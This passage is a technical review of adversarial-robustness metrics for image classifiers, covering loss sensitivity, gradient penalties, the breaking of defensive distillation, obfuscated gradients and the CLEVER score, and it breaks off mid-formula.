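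They also measured how strongly training examples of one class affected the loss on another. The effect was largest within a class, but it spread across classes more on real data than on random images, perhaps because digits share features that random images lack. They concluded that networks probably do not memorize real data, or at least not in the way they memorize noise. The experiment used a tiny network, so it is weaker evidence about large ones.

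Learning and memorizing differed in how unevenly the sensitivity was spread over the examples. The experiment did not test whether a low average sensitivity protects a network from attack. For adversarial examples, Arpit and colleagues used a separate measure, the share of images whose predicted class changes somewhere within a small L-infinity distance. That share was higher for networks trained on noise. To find the changes, they added random noise to each gradient step, because an image can have a gradient of zero while the prediction changes sharply nearby. Any robustness score based only on the gradient at the image itself can miss such changes.

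Later work on memorization has used the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its gradient changes around an example. In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy (2023) measured curvature by comparing the input gradient at a training image with the gradient a small random step away, and averaging the squared difference over the epochs of training. They mislabelled 1% to 10% of the images in three datasets and ranked all the images by curvature. A mislabelled image ranked above a correctly labelled one 84% to 100% of the time. On ImageNet, 45 of the 100 training images with the highest curvature belonged to duplicated pairs with conflicting labels.

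### The toolbox's version

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox has a function named `loss_sensitivity`, whose documentation cites the 2017 study. The function takes a trained classifier and a set of labeled inputs. Nicolae and colleagues define its output as the mean L2 norm of the loss gradient over a test set, which is the formula given at the start. It differs from the original measure by using the L2 norm instead of L1, a finished model instead of the sequence of training updates, and the user's own test points instead of the training examples. These changes make it a different measure, so the study's evidence about memorization does not carry over to it.

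The documentation is also inconsistent about which gradient the function uses. The formula contains the gradient of the loss, but the text above it refers to "the gradients of the classifier logits", and the online manual, Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics*, refers to "the gradients of the prediction". These are three different quantities, as the table shows for the linear classifier with score $3x_1 + 4x_2$. It gives the length of each gradient at three inputs from the positive class.

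| Input | Score | Gradient of the logit | Gradient of the probability | Gradient of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 5 | 0.00023 | 0.00023 |
| (0.2, 0.1) | 1 | 5 | 0.98 | 1.34 |
| (−2, −1), misclassified | −10 | 5 | 0.00023 | 5.00 |

The logit has the same slope everywhere. The probability is steep only near the boundary, so its gradient is as small for a confident mistake as for a confident correct answer. The loss is steepest where the classifier is confidently wrong. The function requires labels as well as inputs and accepts only classifiers that provide loss gradients, so the formula probably describes it correctly.

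A further problem with logit gradients is that they can change while the classifier's probabilities don't, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If that amount varies with the input, say $100x_1$, the gradient of the positive class's logit at (2, 1) changes from (3, 4) to (103, 4), while the probabilities, decisions and loss stay the same. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a 2021 result by Srinivas and Fleuret that one can alter the gradients of a standard classifier arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the loss gradient with respect to the input, because the loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities.

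### What the score measures

The straight-line approximation that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used for L2 and L-infinity attacks extends to any norm. It predicts that a small change $r$ raises the loss by $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y) \cdot r$, with an error that shrinks with the square of the size of $r$ if the loss is smooth. For an attacker limited to changes of size ε, the largest predicted rise is

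$$\max_{\|r\| \le \varepsilon} \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y) \cdot r = \varepsilon\, \|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y)\|_*$$

where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the dual norm, defined as the largest value the product can take for a change of size 1. The L2 norm is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1, which gives the two results described earlier. With an L1 limit, the best plan is to spend the entire budget on the single steepest input value, which gives ε times the gradient's largest entry, its L-infinity norm.

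At the point (0.2, 0.1) in the linear example, the gradient is (−0.81, −1.08) and the loss is 0.31. With the perturbation limited to 0.1 in each norm, the predicted and actual rises in loss are as follows.

| Limit on the change | Norm of the gradient | Predicted rise in loss | Actual largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | L-infinity, 1.08 | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| L2 | L2, 1.34 | 0.134 | 0.161 |
| L-infinity | L1, 1.88 | 0.188 | 0.241 |

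The predictions are fairly good for this small step and all slightly low, because cross-entropy curves upwards as the score falls.

Loss sensitivity multiplied by ε is therefore the average rise in loss that a very weak L2 attacker could cause, to first order. It gives less information about an L-infinity attacker, because the gradient's L1 norm can be anywhere from one to $\sqrt{d}$ times its L2 norm for an image with $d$ values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks, has 150,528 values, so two networks with the same L2 average could differ by a factor of up to 388 in L1. A rise in loss also does not necessarily cause a misclassification. An input with a loss of 0.01 can absorb a much larger rise before it is misclassified than one with a loss of 0.6, and the score does not include the starting loss.

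### The difference from a Lipschitz constant

Nicolae and colleagues describe loss sensitivity as an estimate of the model's Lipschitz constant. For the loss, this is the smallest number $K$ for which

$$|\mathcal{L}(x, y) - \mathcal{L}(x', y)| \le K\,\|x - x'\|_2$$

holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ in a region. If the loss is smooth and the region has no gaps or dents, $K$ equals the largest gradient norm (strictly, the supremum) anywhere in it. The toolbox averages the norm at a few points. An average cannot exceed the largest value at those points, which in turn cannot exceed the largest value in the region, so the score can only underestimate $K$, and there is no limit to how badly.

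The difference matters because a Lipschitz constant, unlike the average, supports a guarantee. In the linear example, the gradient's length is 5 times the probability of the wrong class. It is always below 5 but can get arbitrarily close, so $K$ is 5. The loss at (2, 1) is almost zero and has to reach 0.69 before the classifier errs. Since the loss can rise by at most 5 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.14 can cause an error. This bound is correct, but much smaller than the actual distance of 2. Replacing $K$ with the gradient norm at the point itself, 0.00023, would give a "safe" distance of about 3,000, which is 1,500 times the actual distance.

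A better estimate would at least take the maximum over points sampled around each input, as the CLEVER score does with differences between logits.

### Confidence and the rescaling problem

For the linear classifier, the gradient norm is the length of the weight vector times the probability of the wrong class, and rescaling the weights changes both factors. The two middle rows of the table below come from the earlier example, which divided the weights by ten. The other rows show two more scalings, which make the pattern stranger.

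| Weights | Probability of the correct class | Distance to the boundary | Gradient norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.03, 0.04) | 52% | 2 | 0.024 |
| (0.3, 0.4) | 73% | 2 | 0.13 |
| (3, 4) | 99.995% | 2 | 0.00023 |
| (30, 40) | almost exactly 100% | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁴² |

All four classifiers make the same decision on every input, so they are equally robust. The gradient norm is low for the nearly certain classifier and also fairly low for the one that is nearly guessing. A developer could therefore improve the score by making a classifier either more or less confident, without making it harder to attack. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a number called the temperature during training, which can push a real network towards the bottom row.

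Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, observed the same problem in image networks with a related score, ε-sharpness, which measures how sharply the loss rises around an input. They multiplied or divided the weights and biases of the layer that produces the logits by 100, which does not change any decision. An undefended convolutional network had a sharpness of 22.7 originally, 109.6 after multiplication and 0.095 after division. An adversarially trained network with the same design scored 0.43, so after division the undefended network appeared more robust than the defended one, although it got almost every image wrong under attack. The same reversal occurred with a second design, ResNet18.

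To remove the effect, Yu and colleagues divide the logits by their largest absolute value before computing their own robustness score, which is based on how far the predicted probabilities can shift. Higher scores indicate greater robustness. Under all three scalings, the score stayed between 57.9 and 59.5 for the undefended convolutional network and between 177 and 183 for the defended one. Someone using loss sensitivity could likewise put two classifiers' logits on a common scale before comparing them.

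### A few inputs that dominate the mean

The gradient shrinks as confidence in the correct class grows, so misclassified inputs can dominate the average. Suppose a test set has 99 positive inputs at (2, 1) and one at (−2, −1), which the linear classifier gets wrong. The 99 correct inputs contribute 0.02 to the sum of the gradient norms, and the mistake contributes 5.00, or 99.6% of the total. The average is 0.05, and with two such mistakes it would be 0.10. On data like these, loss sensitivity is approximately the error rate multiplied by the length of the weight vector.

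Real networks show a milder form of this. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, measured the L1 norm of the input gradient on 10,000 ImageNet images for an adversarially trained Swin Transformer, a large modern image network. The norm averaged 37 overall, 11 on the images that the network still classified correctly under a ten-step PGD attack, and 76 on the others. Those others were 41% of the set and accounted for 83% of the overall average. The network misclassified some of them even before the attack, and the gradient norms on those images clustered at high values.

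One can also read these figures as support for the measure, since within this network images with larger gradients tended to be easier to attack. Reporting the average separately for correctly and incorrectly classified inputs would keep that information and prevent readers from mistaking a change in accuracy for a change in robustness.

### Training networks to have small gradients

The best evidence that the input gradient matters for robustness comes from training networks to reduce it. If lowering the gradient makes a network harder to attack, the correlation between the two is not a coincidence.

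The method, double backpropagation, dates from the early 1990s, when Drucker and LeCun used it to help networks generalise. One backward pass computes the input gradient. The program adds the gradient's norm to the loss as a penalty, then runs a second backward pass to compute how each weight affects the total. Ross and Doshi-Velez applied gradient penalties to adversarial robustness in 2017. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues based a version of the penalty on the first-order argument above.

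For years, gradient penalties gave real but modest robustness. Yu and colleagues reimplemented the Ross and Doshi-Velez penalty on CIFAR-10 and tested the networks with attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0-to-255 scale (an L-infinity limit of 8/255). Under a 30-step PGD attack, a ResNet18 network trained with the penalty kept 18.7% accuracy, compared with 0% for an undefended network and 44.3% for an adversarially trained one. A second attack, which does not use cross-entropy, lowered the penalized network's accuracy only to 17.5%, so the penalty had not simply hidden the cross-entropy gradient from the attacker.

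Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues brought the method close to adversarial training on ImageNet. They trained a Swin Transformer to minimise

$$0.8\,\mathcal{L}(x,y) + 1.2\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x,y)\|_1$$

with ε set to 4/255. The constant σ, 0.225, is there because the network receives pixel values divided by that number, so a change of ε in a pixel reaches it as ε/σ. The penalty term is therefore 1.2 times the first-order prediction of how much an L-infinity attacker can raise the loss. The network trained for 100 epochs, starting from a pre-trained version, and saw only unaltered images.

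They tested it with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, one of which needs no gradients. For comparison, they used the strongest adversarial training recipe then available, which uses three PGD steps to make each training image harder to classify.

| Training | No attack | Changes up to 1/255 | Up to 2/255 | Up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
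| Adversarial | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

At the largest of these sizes, the penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training. The two were almost equal at the smallest size, 1/255, where the first-order approximation should be most accurate. However, the adversarial training used changes of 4/255, and it might have done better at 1/255 if it had used that size instead. For still larger changes, up to 32/255, the gap under a 100-step PGD attack stayed below ten percentage points.

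Training took 1.85 seconds per batch with the penalty, 2.94 with adversarial training and 0.75 with neither. Raising the weight on the penalty from 1.2 to 1.4 brought robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered ordinary accuracy by about 1.5 points.

### The role of smooth activation functions

The penalty was not new, so Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues looked for the reason it now worked and found it in the activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output. ReLU has a sharp corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. GeLU and SiLU, which many newer networks use, have similar shapes with the corner smoothed out.

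They took a pre-trained ResNet-50, an older network that uses ReLU, and made two copies, replacing ReLU with GeLU in one and SiLU in the other. The swap destroyed accuracy, so they retrained all three versions for three epochs to recover it. They then trained each version for 50 epochs with the gradient penalty and, separately, with adversarial training. The attack was AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255.

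| Activation | Penalty, no attack | Penalty, under attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9% | 6.8% | 59.5% | 31.6% |
| GeLU | 60.3% | 30.0% | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8% | 30.6% | 60.6% | 33.4% |

Smoothing the ReLU's corner raised robust accuracy by about 23 points with the penalty, but by only one or two with adversarial training. To reduce the penalty, training has to compute how the input gradient changes with the weights. In a ReLU network, the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The second backward pass doesn't account for these jumps, so the weight updates based on it may not reduce the penalty.

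Given this, the earlier disappointing results may reflect the difficulty of reaching small gradients in ReLU networks more than a lack of benefit from small gradients. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also report that training collapsed, even in smooth networks, when the learning rate was too high or the optimiser did not adapt its step sizes. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) continues the research on activation functions by studying how sharply they bend.

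Training a network to have small gradients may cause gradient masking, since the attacks follow those same gradients, but the checks showed little sign of it. The penalised network had 63.6% accuracy on adversarial images made for the adversarially trained network, and 54% on images made by the same attack with its own gradients. If its gradients had been useless to an attacker, the images made for the other network would probably have lowered its accuracy more. Doubling the number of steps in most of AutoAttack's components raised the attack's success by only 0.02 points, and accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the permitted change grew.

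### Equal gradients and unequal robustness

In the same experiments, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues computed the mean L2 norm of the input gradient, which is the toolbox's formula for loss sensitivity, on 3,200 ImageNet images. It was 28.7 for the ordinary network and 0.31 for both of the robust ones. Loss sensitivity therefore separates the ordinary network from the other two by a factor of more than 90, but it doesn't distinguish the penalised network from the adversarially trained one, although their robust accuracies differ by 4.5 points.

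For 1,000 images, the researchers measured the gradient along the straight line from each original to its attacked version. The two networks started at similar values, but the penalised network's gradient grew faster, and the difference appeared a short distance from the original. They suggest that this network may have overfitted to the clean images, where training had rewarded a small gradient. This is a common risk when a measure becomes a training target, so a low loss sensitivity is weaker evidence of robustness for a network trained to achieve it.

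Local linearity error, which uses the loss at points around an image, did better. It compares the loss at a random point between two perturbed versions of the image with what a straight line between their losses would predict. The error averaged 0.000019 for the penalised network and 0.000008 for the adversarially trained one, which matches their order under attack.

The direction of the gradient seems to matter too. In robust networks, the gradient is concentrated on the edges of objects, while in the ordinary network it tends to be larger in flat regions. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained another Swin Transformer to align the gradients of its logits with image edges, without penalising the size of the gradients. It kept 35% accuracy under AutoAttack with changes of up to 4/255. Penalising gradient size is evidently not the only way to make a network robust. However, the gradients may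 also have shrunk as a side effect, so this result does not establish that direction alone is enough.

Newer studies report mixed results. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) reports that controlling derivatives during training improved robust accuracy by 1.04 points (reported uncertainty 0.6) under a ten-step PGD attack with changes of up to 8/255. The gain is small, and a ten-step attack is a fairly weak test.

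*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) aims to reduce the computation needed to find sensitive directions. For a network with 784 input values, its method identifies seven directions without computing any input gradient. Removing those seven from adversarial perturbations eliminated about two thirds of their effect, while removing seven random directions eliminated almost none. Training against the identified directions takes less computation than adversarial training with three PGD steps. However, it is substantially less effective against large perturbations than multi-step adversarial training, a weakness the gradient penalty shares on ImageNet.

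*The Easy Path to Robustness* (2025), a study of which training examples help make a network robust, reports the result that most conflicts with the simple reading of the score, in which lower loss sensitivity means greater robustness. Adversarial training raised the mean of the samples' average input gradient norms, and fewer samples had very low values. On ImageNet, however, the publicly available adversarially trained networks had average gradients 50 to 100 times smaller than those of ordinary networks of the same design.

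Confidence may explain part of the conflict. An ordinary network can classify easy examples with such high confidence that their gradients almost vanish, and a more robust but less confident network would then have larger gradients on those examples. There is a hint of this in the ImageNet figures. An ordinary ResNet-50 still classified about 25 of 10,000 images correctly under attack, and its average L1 gradient norm on those images was 0.03. The adversarially trained version classified far more images correctly under attack, and its average on those was 11.8.

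## Defensive distillation, a defence that scored well and was then broken

A network can lower its input gradients just by becoming more confident, as the rescaling example showed. Defensive distillation, a training method meant to make networks harder to fool, had this effect on real networks. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the method and reported much smaller gradients and a much larger average minimal perturbation. Within a year, Carlini and Wagner had fooled defended networks on every image they tried.

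### The training method

Distillation was originally a way to compress networks. An engineer trains a large network, uses it to label the training images with probabilities, and trains a smaller network on those labels. The large network might give a badly written 7 a 60% probability of being a 7 and a 40% probability of being a 1. This "soft label" carries more information than the label "7" because it also encodes the image's resemblance to a 1.

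Papernot and colleagues kept both networks the same size. They hoped that soft labels would stop the second network from fitting the training images too tightly, and so make it respond more smoothly to small changes. To make the labels softer, they divided the logits $z$ by a temperature $T$ inside the softmax function:

$$F_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_k e^{z_k/T}}$$

If two classes have logits of 10 and 0, the first gets a probability of 99.995% at temperature 1, 73% at temperature 10 and 52% at temperature 100. The method has four steps:

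1. Train a network on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 20 or 100.
2. Run it on the training images at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as soft labels.
3. Train a second network of the same design on the soft labels, again at that temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

### Why the gradients vanish

Papernot and colleagues supported the method with a formula for how fast the probability of class $i$ changes with the input value $x_j$:

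$$F_i' = \frac{F_i}{T} \sum_l F_l\,(z_i' - z_l')$$

The primes denote derivatives with respect to $x_j$. For fixed logits, a higher temperature makes the derivatives of the probabilities smaller. They reasoned that training at a high temperature would build this low sensitivity into the weights, so that it would remain when the temperature was set back to 1. They presented this as an intuition that needed further formal analysis.

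The flaw is that the logits change during training to compensate for the temperature. The training loss depends on the logits only after they are divided by $T$, so the network can fit its labels by learning logits about $T$ times larger. At temperature 1, these larger logits enter the softmax undivided. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) measured the average L1 norm of the logits on MNIST networks as 5.8 without distillation and 482 with distillation at temperature 100.

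Larger logits have steeper slopes, which alone would increase the gradient, but the formula also multiplies by the probabilities, which shrink much faster than the slopes grow. A class whose logit is 1 below the largest in an ordinary network is about 100 below it in the distilled one, which gives it a probability of roughly $e^{-100}$, or $4 \times 10^{-44}$. The earlier linear classifier's gradient nearly vanished in the same way when its weights grew from (0.3, 0.4) to (30, 40), but on the boundary, where the two classes tie, it became 100 times longer. The loss is almost flat around most inputs and extremely steep close to the boundary.

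None of this moves the boundary, because multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves their order unchanged. Papernot and colleagues also note that, with ideal training, the second network would reproduce the first one's probabilities exactly. It would then have the same boundary and the same minimal perturbations, so any real increase in distance to the boundary would have to come from imperfect copying.

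### The evidence for the defence

Papernot and colleagues tested the method on two nine-layer networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. Their attack, taken from their earlier work, changes a few input values by a large amount. It ranks the values by how strongly they affect the network's outputs, sets the highest-ranked ones to a fixed high value, and repeats this until the network predicts a chosen wrong class or the attack has changed 112 values. They set this limit because a person or an anomaly detector could notice a larger change. To measure success rates, they took 100 images from each dataset and targeted each of the nine wrong classes, for 900 attempts per network.

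| Result | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 95.89% | 0.45% (T = 100) | 87.89% | 5.11% (T = 100) |
| Average minimal share of input values changed | 1.55% | 13.79% (T = 20) | 0.39% | 2.56% (T = 50) |
| Test accuracy | 99.51% | 99.05% (T = 20) | 80.95% | 81.39% (T = 20) |

The average minimal perturbation rose almost ninefold on MNIST and more than sixfold on CIFAR-10, with almost no effect on accuracy.

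The gradients shrank far more. Papernot and colleagues computed the mean size of the output gradients for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Distillation at temperature 100 cut the number of images with a mean above 0.001 from 4,763 to 172, and raised the number with a mean below $10^{-40}$ from 8 to 7,908. They summarised this as a reduction by a factor of up to $10^{30}$. But their software used 32-bit numbers, which lose precision below about $10^{-38}$, so for most images the factor mainly reflects the limits of that number format.

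The MNIST distances have a similar problem. The average rose from 12 changed pixels to 108, just below the 112-pixel limit at which the attack stopped. Almost 99% of the 900 attempts failed at the distillation temperature that gave this average. An average so close to the limit suggests that most of the "minimal perturbations" were failed searches recorded at or near it.

Papernot and colleagues acknowledged that other attacks might still work, including the penalised search of Szegedy and colleagues and the fast gradient sign method. They argued that the defence would not start an arms race, because existing attacks were designed to be nearly optimal against any network. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defence also resisted the fast gradient sign method.

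### The defended networks measured again

The same month, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence on MNIST by slightly modifying Papernot and colleagues' attack. They divided the logits by the training temperature before computing the gradients, to restore the gradients to a usable size, and simplified how the attack chose pixels. Against a network distilled at temperature 100, the attack reached the chosen wrong class in 96.4% of attempts and changed 36 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, it succeeded in 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels on average. Carlini and Wagner caution that this comparison is not entirely fair because they had adapted the attack to the distilled network.

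Carlini and Wagner then applied the stronger attack described earlier, whose penalty term is a difference between logits. The penalty's gradient doesn't pass through the softmax, so it doesn't vanish when the network is nearly certain. Distillation makes this gradient larger, and the search for the penalty's weight $c$ compensates for the change of scale. The attack succeeded on 100% of the images in both datasets and under all three norms. The table gives its mean distances without distillation and with distillation at temperature 100.

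| Norm and images | Easiest wrong class, ordinary | Easiest wrong class, distilled | Random wrong class, ordinary | Random wrong class, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 8.5 | 10 | 16 | 19 |
| L0, CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 7.4 | 13 | 15 |
| L2, MNIST | 1.36 | 1.7 | 1.76 | 2.2 |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L-infinity, MNIST | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

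The columns for the easiest wrong class estimate the average minimal perturbation. On MNIST in L0, the norm Papernot and colleagues used, distillation raised this estimate from 8.5 pixels to 10. In the original evaluation, the estimate rose from 12 pixels to 108.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That is fair for MNIST but a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the L2 distance about doubled. Even the doubled distance, 0.36, is less than half the 0.85 measured with DeepFool on the undefended network. The 0.002 in the last row is probably a misprint, because the distances for random and the hardest wrong classes both almost doubled.

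The clearest evidence comes from varying the temperature. Carlini and Wagner trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and attacked them with both methods. As in the original study, the success rate of Papernot and colleagues' attack fell quickly as the temperature rose. With the stronger L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and mean distance to the adversarial examples was −0.05, so raising the temperature only made the weaker attack fail more often.

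In *Improving Defensive Distillation using Teacher Assistant*, Mandal and Guo (2023) used the Carlini-Wagner attacks on networks distilled at temperatures from 1 to 40 and found that the average distance generally rose with temperature on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This agrees with the rise in the table for CIFAR-10 but conflicts with the lack of correlation for MNIST. They limited the L0 and L-infinity attacks to 1,000 steps, so incomplete searches may explain part of the increase. They also concede that distillation gives no substantial protection against modern attacks in most cases.

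Dividing the logits by the temperature made one older attack, the penalised search of Szegedy and colleagues, work against defensive distillation. Another, the fast gradient sign method, still failed after the same change, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why.

### Gradient masking and the two measures

Defensive distillation is an example of gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the gradients an attacker would use to find them vanish, because the model's output probabilities are so close to 0 or 1 that the computer rounds them off.

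An attacker can get around masked gradients by using another model's gradients. Carlini and Wagner made adversarial images for an ordinary MNIST network and tried them on a distilled one. They required the wrong class to lead by a set margin in the ordinary network's logits, because images that fool one network decisively are more likely to fool another. A margin of 20 was enough for nearly all the images to fool a second ordinary network, and a margin of 40 was enough for nearly all of them to fool the distilled one. *A Tutorial on Adversarial Learning Attacks and Countermeasures* (2022) describes another attack that beat distillation without access to the network's gradients. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017), written by researchers who had helped develop the original defence, accepts that attackers could evade it and proposes a variant with an extra class for suspicious inputs.

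The two measures failed for different reasons. Loss sensitivity was low because the gradients were tiny at the test images, so a more careful calculation would have given the same good score. The gradients had shrunk because the scale of the logits had changed, which has almost nothing to do with the distance to the boundary. The average minimal perturbation was a sound measure, but it was badly estimated because the attack's failures were mistaken for long distances. A better attack corrected the estimate.

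Distillation can also raise the usual loss-sensitivity score instead of lowering it. Papernot and colleagues measured gradients of the probabilities, which are nearly the same size as the loss gradient where the network is confident and right. Where it is confident and wrong, the loss gradient grows with the logits, by a factor of about 100 at temperature 100. The distilled CIFAR-10 networks misclassified about a fifth of the test images, so their mean loss gradient could well have risen even though the gradient on most images fell to zero.

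### Seven of nine defences

Later defences were broken too. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, but none came with a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking that results from the defence's design. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the seventh partially, using perturbations no larger than the original papers had allowed.

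They found three causes and a way for an attacker to get around each. Some defences include a step with no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, turns a pixel brightness of 0.66 into the digits 1111110000, so a slight change in brightness usually changes nothing and occasionally flips a digit. The attacker runs the network as usual but substitutes a smooth approximation of that step when computing the gradient. Other defences alter the image at random before classifying it, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A third group passes the image through such a long chain of computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. One example is PixelDefend, which first cleans the image with a generative model. Athalye and colleagues got past it by computing the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged.

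The table shows accuracy under attack for L-infinity changes of up to 0.031, or about 8/255.

| Defence | Images | Original evaluation | Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at this size of change. Adding thermometer encoding made the network less robust, apparently because it was trained against a weak attack. Adversarial training and a variant of it were the two defences without obfuscated gradients, and Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness claimed for either. Peer review was not catching the problem, though nine papers from one conference cannot establish how common it is in general.

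### Checks for a failed attack

Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs that gradients are misleading an attack:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one that takes many steps.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
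- A larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.

They warn that these signs may not cover every case. Papernot and colleagues' results could not be checked for the third sign, because their attack was limited to changing 112 values. The second sign was already present in the original results for thermometer encoding with adversarial training. Adversarial images made for another network had cut its accuracy to 67%, while the supposedly stronger gradient attack had left it at 80%.

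Evaluators still use these checks. *Fluently Lying* (2026), a study of an object detector, calls the second sign the primary signature of obfuscated gradients and reports the opposite pattern for its own model. According to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026), AutoAttack was introduced to make evaluations less prone to such problems, and many models that had seemed reliable did much worse when tested with it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, finds no single procedure that covers deterministic models, randomised models, models with several kinds of input and AI agents.

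Another check replaces the gradient with random noise. *Keep It Real* (2025) applied it to a defence that compresses images before classifying them. The attack did about as well with noise as with the real gradient, which suggests that masking explained the defence's apparent robustness.

*DRIFT* (2025) tests the gradient directly. It measures the gradient's length with the defence switched on, then moves the image a tiny distance in ten random directions and compares the actual change in loss with the change the gradient predicts. For its ImageNet defence, the median length was 1.67, and the predicted and actual slopes nearly matched. Both measurements are necessary, because on a distilled network the predicted and actual slopes would match only by both being almost zero, and only the gradient's length would reveal the problem.

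Gradients can also vanish in networks without an added defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) studied networks that read marks on ballots and often give one answer a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. Rounding then produced gradients of zero during attacks on two of the networks. On a third, the attack's success did not rise steadily with the size of the permitted change, which is close to the fifth warning sign. A modified loss based on differences between logits solved the problem, much as the logit-based penalty had for distilled networks nine years earlier.

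## The CLEVER score and the prediction of distance from gradients

Defensive distillation seemed to raise the average minimal perturbation because the attack used to measure it was weak. Estimating the distance without an attack would avoid this problem. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), an estimate that uses only a classifier's logits and their gradients.

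### The bound behind the score

Suppose a classifier predicts class $c$ for an image $x_0$. Its lead over another class $j$ is the gap between their logits, $g_j(x) = f_c(x) - f_j(x)$, and the prediction can change to $j$ only where this gap reaches zero. If the gap shrinks by at most $L_j$ per unit of distance, an attacker has to move the image by at least $g_j(x_0)/L_j$. The smallest of these quotients over all other classes is a lower bound on the minimal perturbation:

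$$\Delta(x_0) \ge \min\Big\{\min_{j \neq c}\frac{g_j(x_0)}{L_j},\; R\Big\}, \qquad L_j = \max_{\|x-x_0\| \le R} \|\nabla g_j(x)\|_*$$

Here $L_j$ is the local Lipschitz constant of the gap in a ball of radius $R$ around the image, and the star marks the dual norm. The bound is capped at $R$ because, as Nicolae and colleagues explain, the constant may not hold outside the ball.

For the linear classifier with score $3x_1 + 4x_2$, the gap at (2, 1) is 10 and the gradient has length 5 everywhere, so the bound is 10/5 = 2, which is the exact distance. Dividing the weights by ten gives a gap of 1 and a gradient length of 0.5, so the bound is still 1/0.5 = 2, although rescaling the logits can change loss sensitivity enormously.

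When the boundary is curved, the bound depends on the size of the ball. For the earlier classifier with score $x_1 x_2 - 1$, the gap at (3, 1) is 2, and the length of the gradient at any point equals that point's distance from the origin. A ball of radius 5 contains gradients as long as 8.16, which gives a bound of 0.245, well below the true distance of 0.662. Shrinking the ball to a radius of 0.54 raises the bound to 0.54. This is its maximum, because the bound is capped at the radius $R$ and a smaller ball would lower it.

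### Estimating the steepest gradient

Computing the logits takes a single run of the network, but computing $L_j$ requires finding the steepest point in a ball that has 150,528 dimensions for an ImageNet image. *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (Jordan, 2020) shows that such constants are hard even to approximate.

One could sample random points in the ball and keep the largest gradient norm. This would usually fall short of the true maximum, and dividing by it would overstate the distance. CLEVER tries to correct the shortfall with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods:

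1. Pick 1,024 random points in the ball and compute the gradient norm of the logit gap at each.
2. Keep only the largest norm in the batch.
3. Repeat this for 500 batches, which gives 500 maxima.
4. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima.
5. Use the distribution's upper limit as the estimate of $L_j$, and divide the logit gap by it.

The choice of distribution comes from the Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem. It says that if the maxima of ever larger batches settle into a limiting distribution after rescaling, that distribution belongs to one of three families. The reverse Weibull family is the one with a finite upper limit, which gradient norms also have if $L_j$ is finite. The probability that a maximum is at most $y$ is

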